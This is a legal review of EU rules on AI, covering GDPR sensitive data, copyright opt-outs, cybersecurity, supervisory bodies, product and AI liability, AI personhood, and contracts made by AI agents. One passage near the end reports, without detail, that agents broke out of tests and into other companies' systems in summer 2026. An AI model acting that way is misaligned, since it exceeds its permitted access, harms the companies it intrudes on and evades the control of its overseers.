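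That case was about how Meta tracks people online. Novelli and colleagues extend it to AI training, arguing that the test is whether the developer could infer a sensitive trait. Machine learning is good at such inferences, so much of an ordinary web dataset might count as sensitive. Article 9 has no general balancing test that the developer could rely on, and its research exception doesn't cover commercial use. The paper doesn't discuss Article 9's exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. That exception would help with a politician's speeches, but not with what people write online about a neighbour's illness.

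Users who write about themselves in prompts can consent when they register, but an employee who pastes in a colleague's sick note to draft an email can't consent for the colleague. The employee may share responsibility for sending the note. The company is probably solely responsible for any later storage or leak, and Novelli and colleagues doubt that it could justify either.

They therefore propose a new exemption from Article 9 for training socially beneficial AI, especially in medicine, education and employment. It would have strong safeguards, similar to those the AI Act requires when providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The exemption is needed if their reading of the *Meta* case is right. But they don't draft it or say who would decide what is socially beneficial, which is a difficult question for a model with many uses.

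Novelli and colleagues also argue that a model can itself be personal data if someone could realistically extract people's details from it. A company would then need a legal basis even to download the model, and people could in theory demand its deletion. The Hamburg data protection authority took the opposite view in July 2024. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a position closer to the paper's. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must assess each case. The Board also accepted that legitimate interests can justify training if the developer passes the legal test for relying on them.

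Courts and lawmakers have since moved in the developers' direction. Meta had paused training on European users' posts in 2024 after the Irish regulator raised concerns. In May 2025 a Cologne appeal court, in summary proceedings, refused to stop it from using public posts. That November the Commission proposed an exemption from Article 9 of the GDPR for AI development. It would cover sensitive data that remain in a dataset despite efforts to keep them out, if removing them would take disproportionate effort and the developer stops them from appearing in outputs. Novelli and colleagues wanted a similar exemption, but one that required the developer to show a social benefit.

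In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it heavily. Novelli and colleagues infer that a language model's ranking of job applicants would also count if it largely determines who gets the job, even if a manager signs off. The GDPR generally prohibits such decisions. Explicit consent is one of the few exceptions, but people who need a job are rarely free to refuse consent.

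### Copyright and the opt-out

Training also involves copying protected works, and asking every author for a licence is as impractical as asking everybody for consent. For copyright, however, the EU's 2019 directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Companies may mine works for commercial purposes unless the rights holder has opted out, which for online content must be done in a machine-readable way. The AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for recognising and respecting these opt-outs.

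Novelli and colleagues think the exception can cover training, but see several difficulties. A developer may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. If "mining" means training in the narrow sense, the developer would have to delete the works before testing the model, so they recommend a broader reading. The exception covers copying but not the changes often needed to prepare a text for training. It also must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and a model that writes news summaries may compete with the newspapers it was trained on.

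*Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Dornis and Stober, 2025) goes further, arguing that training a generative model is fundamentally different from text and data mining, so the exception doesn't apply at all. A German authors' rights group funded the study behind the article. The AI Act's reference to the opt-out counts against this argument, because the reference would make little sense if training fell outside the exception.

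German courts have begun to rule on how copyright law applies to generative AI. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court allowed the non-profit LAION to copy a photograph for a training dataset, but it relied on a separate exception for scientific research. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a music rights society. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, that this amounted to copying, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover it. The court also held OpenAI responsible for lyrics its models produced in response to simple prompts. Novelli and colleagues had expected the person who wrote the prompt to be liable first, with the developer perhaps liable as well.

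### The gap in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software. All products must meet basic requirements, such as security updates and protection against unauthorised access. "Important" products, including operating systems, browsers and password managers, face stricter checks. Novelli and colleagues object that the law doesn't mention general-purpose models. The AI Act requires cybersecurity only for high-risk systems and models with systemic risk, so a medium-sized model may face only basic requirements even if thousands of firms build on it.

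They compare such a model to an operating system. A hidden weakness in it would expose every product built on it, and fixing the flaw once at the source is cheaper than fixing it in thousands of products. They therefore propose putting all general-purpose models on the list of important products. The comparison works well for popular models but less well for small ones that hardly anyone uses. The proposal makes no exception for these, although the same paper criticises the AI Act for ignoring context.

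They also point out that the law covers products but only some services, so a model that customers use through the cloud could fall outside it. The EU's NIS2 directive partly fills this gap by requiring important cloud providers to manage risks and report serious incidents within 24 hours.

Lawmakers adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024 without the change. The Act's list of important products includes virtual assistants for smart homes but has no entry for general-purpose models. Most of its requirements apply from December 2027.

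### Who should supervise

The AI Act created several bodies to help enforce these rules. The AI Office prepares decisions for the Commission. The AI Board, with one representative per member state, coordinates and advises. An Advisory Forum represents companies, civil society and researchers, and a Scientific Panel of independent experts advises mainly on general-purpose models. Each member state also needs a notifying authority, which approves the outside assessors, and a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale.

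Novelli and colleagues find the clearest overlap between the Forum and the Panel, which both supply outside expertise, and propose merging them. This seems a mistake. They describe the Forum as "an institutionalised form of lobbying", whereas the Panel can alert the Commission that a particular model poses a systemic risk. Companies shouldn't sit on the body that issues alerts about their own products. The paper's fallback, a joint annual report and a clearer division of tasks, would avoid this conflict of interest.

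The AI Office's role also overlaps with that of the data protection authorities. The AI Office might welcome a new medical system for its benefits while the authorities insist on strict limits to its use of patient data. Novelli and colleagues suggest a coordination hub where the bodies concerned would decide together, and a unit that collects examples of good and bad practice. They would also consider turning the AI Office into an independent agency like the European Medicines Agency. It could then take binding decisions with less political influence, but might lose touch with the EU's other institutions.

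Novelli and colleagues' most important proposal concerns the AI Board, which cannot make binding decisions in disputes between national authorities. The European Data Protection Board has that power under the GDPR, and it proved necessary when other countries objected to Ireland's handling of large technology companies. The researchers fear that a government with authoritarian leanings could tolerate illegal facial recognition and nobody would correct it. The Act lets the Commission rule on a national measure against an AI system if another country objects, but this is little help when an authority takes no measure.

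The EU has kept the Forum and the Panel separate and left the AI Office inside the Commission. The Panel has 60 experts and first met in 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and those built into very large platforms and search engines. This takes some of the biggest cases away from national authorities, which reduces the risk of repeating Ireland's problems with GDPR enforcement. But Novelli and colleagues had warned that the AI Office would have to compete for experts with some of the world's richest companies, and the Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

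A country can create a new agency, use an existing one, or set up a "competence centre" inside an existing agency, where lawyers and computer scientists work on cases together. Novelli and colleagues prefer the last two options for Germany, because a new agency takes time to build and may know little about individual industries.

Mazur, in *What should be the role of DPAs*, reports on research into data protection authorities' legal role under the Act and their record on AI, and concludes that they are well suited to overseeing high-risk systems. Most of them have already handled cases about automated decisions. The Act requires countries to assign oversight of some sensitive uses, such as law enforcement, either to these authorities or to others that meet the same conditions, a provision quoted in GDPR Blog's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024).

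Experience with automated decisions is a good argument for this choice in hiring and credit scoring, but a weaker one for AI in lifts or medical devices, where the main danger is physical. The choice also would not make enforcement consistent. Zhou (2025) blames the GDPR's reliance on national authorities for uneven application and weak deterrence, and expects similar problems under the AI Act.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a survey of national plans up to July 2025, found that most countries were turning to existing bodies to supervise AI, and that some but not all included their data protection authority. Only Poland and Spain had proposed a new AI supervisor, according to Cullen International's *Few EU countries have yet designated authorities to enforce new EU rules* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2026), told members of the European Parliament that countries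 had chosen differently from what many early commentators expected mainly because the Act focuses on the market. Governments have followed the governance paper's practical advice more than the case for data protection authorities.

Many countries also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities and a single point of contact. In March 2026 the Commission's list had only eight of the 27 contact points (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* takes its figure from the Commission's first list and warns of fragmentation. With that many authorities, the AI Board's lack of power to settle their disagreements looks like a bigger problem than it did in 2024.

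## Liability for harm caused by AI, 2023 to 2026

The AI Office can fine a company or recall its model, but neither measure compensates people the model has harmed. In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi define accountability as answerability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to an authority. This requires that the authority is recognised and can ask questions, and that the power of whoever must answer is limited. Liability is an obligation to pay for harm. A hospital that must explain to a regulator why it bought a diagnostic tool is accountable even if the tool has hurt nobody, and a manufacturer may be liable for a faulty product even if it took every care.

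Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi divide accountability into seven features: who answers, to whom, for what, in which context, by what standards, through what process and with what consequences, which could include paying damages. The list is useful for designing oversight, but it doesn't show who should bear a loss when everyone behaved properly.

### The two proposals of 2022

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability. One revised the Product Liability Directive of 1985 and extended it to software, including AI. That directive imposes strict liability, which means that a producer pays for damage from a defective product even if nobody was careless. The other, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims based on fault, where the victim must prove that somebody's wrongful conduct caused the harm. It would have left national fault rules in place but made the proof easier.

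The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the proposal, describes its two main tools. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. They could also have presumed a causal link between a company's breach and a system's output, which the company could try to rebut. For example, if a vendor had breached the AI Act by training a hiring tool on poor data, a rejected applicant would still have had to prove the breach and show that the tool's output harmed her. But the court would have presumed that the breach influenced the output if it probably had.

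In *Generative AI in EU law*, Novelli and colleagues welcomed the proposed product rules for recognising that a system can become defective through what it learns after sale, and the proposed fault rules for covering violations of fundamental rights and claims against private users. But they also found three weaknesses, which they attributed largely to the proposals' dependence on the AI Act.

### Which models the fault rules would have covered

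A general-purpose model has no set purpose, so the high-risk label fits it badly. In *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025) adds that the ability of such models to perform unanticipated tasks affects liability.

Novelli and colleagues proposed applying evidence disclosure and the presumption of causality to all providers of general-purpose models, including openly licensed ones. They reasoned that the AI Act requires these providers to keep records, so the providers should have the evidence to disclose. They suggested that models used in low-risk areas, such as video games, could be exempt.

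This would have helped victims, but the reasoning fails for many openly licensed models, because the final Act exempts their providers from having to produce technical documentation. The exemption for video games is also awkward, since the same model can voice a game character and rank job applicants. The paper also overstates the original gap, because Article 4(5) of the proposal let courts presume causation even for systems outside the high-risk list if the claimant would otherwise find it excessively difficult to prove.

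### Whether less randomness means less fault

Both proposals treated a breach of the AI Act's requirements as a sign of fault or defect. Those requirements include analysing the risks of a system's intended use, which the developer of a general-purpose model can hardly do in full. Novelli and colleagues therefore recommend extra tests for generative models. Regulators would check whether the developer had limited the randomness of outputs, monitored the model, and measured the uncertainty of its answers.

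One of the techniques they list is temperature scaling. A language model gives every possible next word a score z, and a setting called temperature, T, determines how strongly the model favours high scores:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Suppose a medical chatbot is choosing between a safe dose and a dangerous one, and the dangerous one scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the chatbot recommends the dangerous dose 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 0.1 almost always. Lowering the temperature makes the chatbot more consistent but also more dangerous. Top-k sampling, which restricts the choice to the k highest-scoring words, has the same problem, because with k = 1 the chatbot would always recommend the dangerous dose. Similarly, a hiring tool with no randomness can still mark down every woman.

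Limiting a chatbot's randomness is poor evidence that the product is safe. Failing to limit it is somewhat better evidence of fault, since a developer who skips a precaution that everybody else takes may well have been careless. Measuring the chatbot's uncertainty is more promising. If a company's records show that uncertainty about a dose was high and the chatbot gave the dose without a warning, that would help prove both fault and defect. The absence of such a record proves little, because a model's answer can be wrong even when its measured uncertainty is low.

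Randomness also makes a harmful answer hard to prove. A patient who types the same question again in front of a judge may get a different, sensible answer, so she needs a record of the original conversation.

### Evidence that nobody has to keep

A record of how the AI system performed may not exist. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but Novelli and colleagues note that providers of standard general-purpose models have no duty to record how their models perform in use. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, but that duty is much narrower than a duty to keep logs. The product liability rules required disclosure for all AI systems, but neither proposal specified what companies had to disclose.

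Novelli and colleagues propose that duties to keep and disclose records should cover standard models, and that the law should list what the records must contain. They suggest a report with the exact time of the incident, logs of the user's interaction with the model, proof that the provider followed the relevant standards, and documentation showing that the training data were representative. Outside auditors could verify some of this.

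Storing chatbot conversations is the most useful of the paper's three remedies, because a log of what the chatbot told a patient is better evidence than any general description of the model. But keeping everyone's conversations in case one leads to a lawsuit would create a large collection of health and other private data, and the paper doesn't suggest how long companies should keep it.

Novelli and colleagues also want developers to tell people when a model may have harmed them, since people don't sue over harm they don't know about. They propose incentives such as partnerships with auditing firms. These seem unlikely to persuade a company to alert potential claimants, so a legal duty would probably work better.

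### The withdrawal and the new product rules

The European Commission sent lawmakers an updated version of the AI Liability Directive in July 2024 but gave up on the proposal seven months later. In the annexes to its work programme of 11 February 2025, *Anhänge zum Arbeitsprogramm der Kommission für 2025* (2025), it gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and promised to assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), published on 6 October.

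Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the February announcement followed a speech in Paris by US Vice President JD Vance criticising European AI rules, but adds that the proposal's prospects had not looked good before then. In Parliament, the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, while Axel Voss, who led the work on it, wanted to continue.

According to Euronews, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argued that member states would have applied the directive in different ways. That is true of many directives, and national fault rules also differ without a directive. Her argument better supports a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. A study by Parliament's research service had recommended a regulation covering software in general in September 2024.

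The revised product rules did become law, as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Member states must have national rules in place by 9 December 2026, and these will apply to products placed on the market or put into service from that day. The 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, still governs older products. Novelli and colleagues cite the new directive by its draft numbering, which no longer matches:

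| Subject | Article in the 2024 paper | Article in the final directive |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of learning after sale | 6(c) | 7(2)(c) |
| Disclosure of evidence | 8 | 9 |
| Burden of proof | 9 | 10 |
| Defect presumed after a breach of safety rules | 9(2)(b) | 10(2)(b) |

The scope problem disappeared with the withdrawal of the rules that had it. The product rules cover software regardless of its risk category, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The problem with intended purpose is smaller now, because courts must consider any reasonably foreseeable use of a product. It remains where a claimant wants to rely on a breach of the AI Act, whose high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

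The disclosure problem remains almost entirely unsolved. Article 9 covers "relevant evidence that is at the defendant's disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets. Courts can require a company to present the evidence in an understandable form. But the rules still do not list what the evidence must contain or require companies to create records, so a company that kept no logs may have no evidence to disclose.

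### An injury from a medical chatbot

Suppose that in January 2027 a company launches a chatbot that advises patients on their medicines. The chatbot tells a man to take ten times the correct dose, and he suffers kidney damage. Under the European Union's new rules, he must prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but he doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

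Damage is easy to establish because the directive covers personal injury and the resulting losses, such as lost wages. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient can show the court a screenshot and his medical records to make the claim plausible, then ask for the company's test results and logs.

Several presumptions could help the patient. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the patient shows that the chatbot breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury or obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the injury is typical of that defect, as an overdose injury would be. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect or a causal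 link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

The defendant can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but this is unconvincing because chatbots are well known to produce false information. A line in the terms of use excluding liability would have no effect. A clear warning to check every dose with a pharmacist might matter more, because it affects what safety people can expect. The court may reduce the damages if the patient was also at fault. If a defect in the underlying language model made the chatbot defective, the model's supplier may also be liable.

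The company's best defence may be that bad advice isn't a defective product. In the *Krone* case (2021), a newspaper mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. The Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also says that information is not a product. The patient would reply that the chatbot's software composes the advice rather than just carrying it as a newspaper does, so a dangerous answer is a failure of the software itself. His reply seems stronger, but the question is still open.

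His position would be weaker if he had asked a general chatbot. Under existing case law, software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so he might not be able to rely on a breach of medical device rules. He could still argue that people foreseeably ask general chatbots about their medicines.

### A job lost to a biased screening tool

Suppose a tool gives women's CVs lower scores and an employer rejects a qualified applicant because of it. She may be able to prove the bias with statistics. But the directive compensates only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of private data, so her claim for lost salary fails however bad the tool is.

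Her one possible claim is for personal injury, which includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, if the rejection caused a depressive illness. Even then, she would recover the losses that result from the illness, such as the cost of therapy, but not the salary, which she lost because of the rejection. She would also have to persuade the court that a biased ranking made the tool "defective", which here means unsafe.

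She can sue the employer under equality law instead. EU rules on sex discrimination already require the employer to prove that there was no discrimination if she establishes facts that suggest it. Getting those facts is harder, because the Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, although a refusal to give any information can count against the employer. If the ranking counts as an automated decision, data protection law may also entitle her to an explanation of the logic involved.

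A claim against the vendor is harder. She has no contract with it and would normally have to prove fault and causation under national law, and the rules on purely financial losses vary by country. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives discrimination in recruitment as its example of a claim the withdrawn directive would have simplified. Under the directive, she could have asked a court for the vendor's test results and used the presumption to connect a breach of the AI Act to her low score. She would still have had to show that the low score caused her rejection.

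She therefore still had a remedy after the withdrawal, but the withdrawal made the employer much easier to pursue than the company that built the tool. That is a poor result if the employer had no realistic way to detect the bias.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

A more radical answer would be to make the AI system itself liable. Companies are legal persons that can own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the Commission consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, but by 2020 Parliament opposed legal personality for AI.

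In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor argue that whether AI systems should be legal persons depends partly on how personhood is understood. On a "singularist" view, it is a single status that an entity either has or lacks. On a "clustered" view, it is a bundle of separate rights and duties, so lawmakers could let an AI system hold money or make contracts without giving it anything like human rights. They also find that interest in broad rights for AI rises and falls with optimism about the technology. They think that courts are unlikely to grant personhood without legislation, and that AI systems would first have to gain legitimacy by taking part in social life over a long period.

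In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant make the main case against giving robots legal personhood. They warn that people would use artificial persons to escape their own liability, as some use shell companies, and that victims would have no effective way to hold an artificial person to account. If a robot has €10,000 in its account and causes €1 million of damage, the victim needs a claim against somebody else to recover the remaining €990,000.

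The clustered view makes personhood for AI more coherent, but it doesn't answer this objection. The owner would have to fund the robot's account or insure it, so lawmakers could require the owner to carry insurance without making the robot a legal person.

### AI agents and other people's contracts

AI agents make these questions more urgent because they plan tasks and carry them out through other software, for example by ordering goods or sending emails. In their April working paper, *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) examine how EU law should treat these agents. Both have written with members of this group, but neither is on Yale's staff. The paper deals with the AI Act and contracts, and leaves compensation for injuries mostly to existing law.

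AI agents would not become legal persons. A contract made by an agent would be valid even if no human had reviewed it, and it would normally bind the "principal", the person or company that deploys the agent. If a shop's agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of 100, the shop would have to pay for 1,000, unless the seller acted in bad faith or the agent had obviously exceeded its authority.

Because an error or a manipulated prompt could make this ruinous, Hacker and Holweg propose a statutory list of acts that agents may not perform, or may perform only with extra safeguards. The list could include selling core assets, restructuring a company and making commitments above a threshold such as €1 million, depending on the sector. There is a precedent in German law, under which a general commercial agent has no power to sell the principal's whole business.

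Below that level they suggest a "traffic light" that shows what an agent may do. The principal would choose from standard grades of authority, shown to humans by a colour code and to other machines by a digital certificate. The principal could not rely on undisclosed limits against the other party unless that party knew or should have known about them.

Hacker and Holweg give the example of Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after its chatbot misled a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. With a traffic light, they write, the airline could have signalled that the chatbot had no authority to grant discounts, and any promise of one would have been void. That would give businesses certainty, but the customer could lose out. A company could give its chatbot very little authority and still let it promise whatever keeps people buying. The system would need a rule that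 a company remains liable for misleading statements, whatever colour the light shows.

Hacker and Holweg see no major urgency to reform the AI Act, partly because product liability and other laws also cover agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) includes the revised product rules among the many laws that bind agent providers. Gardhouse, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, is less satisfied and points to harm that emerges when agents interact, even though no single output is harmful. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models acknowledges this risk but gives no guidance on reducing it at the level of agent interactions.

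Product liability also offers little protection against financial loss, the harm agents are most likely to cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault, but not for lost money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes. The shop with 1,000 chairs is in the same position. It must pay the seller, and its only realistic claim against the agent's developer is under a contract that the developer probably wrote.

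The directive applies even less to the incidents of summer 2026, in which agents broke out of tests and into other companies' systems. Only natural persons can claim under it, so a hacked company cannot. A developer can also escape liability by proving that it had not yet placed the product on the market or put it into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) links such incidents, including those during testing, to renewed calls for an AI liability law.

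Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties supporting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen were split in October 2026 over whether to bring back AI liability rules. A Green member of Parliament argued for new rules, saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Product liability already covers exploding chargers, so the applicant who lost a job and the shop that has to pay for 900 unwanted chairs are stronger arguments for a new law.
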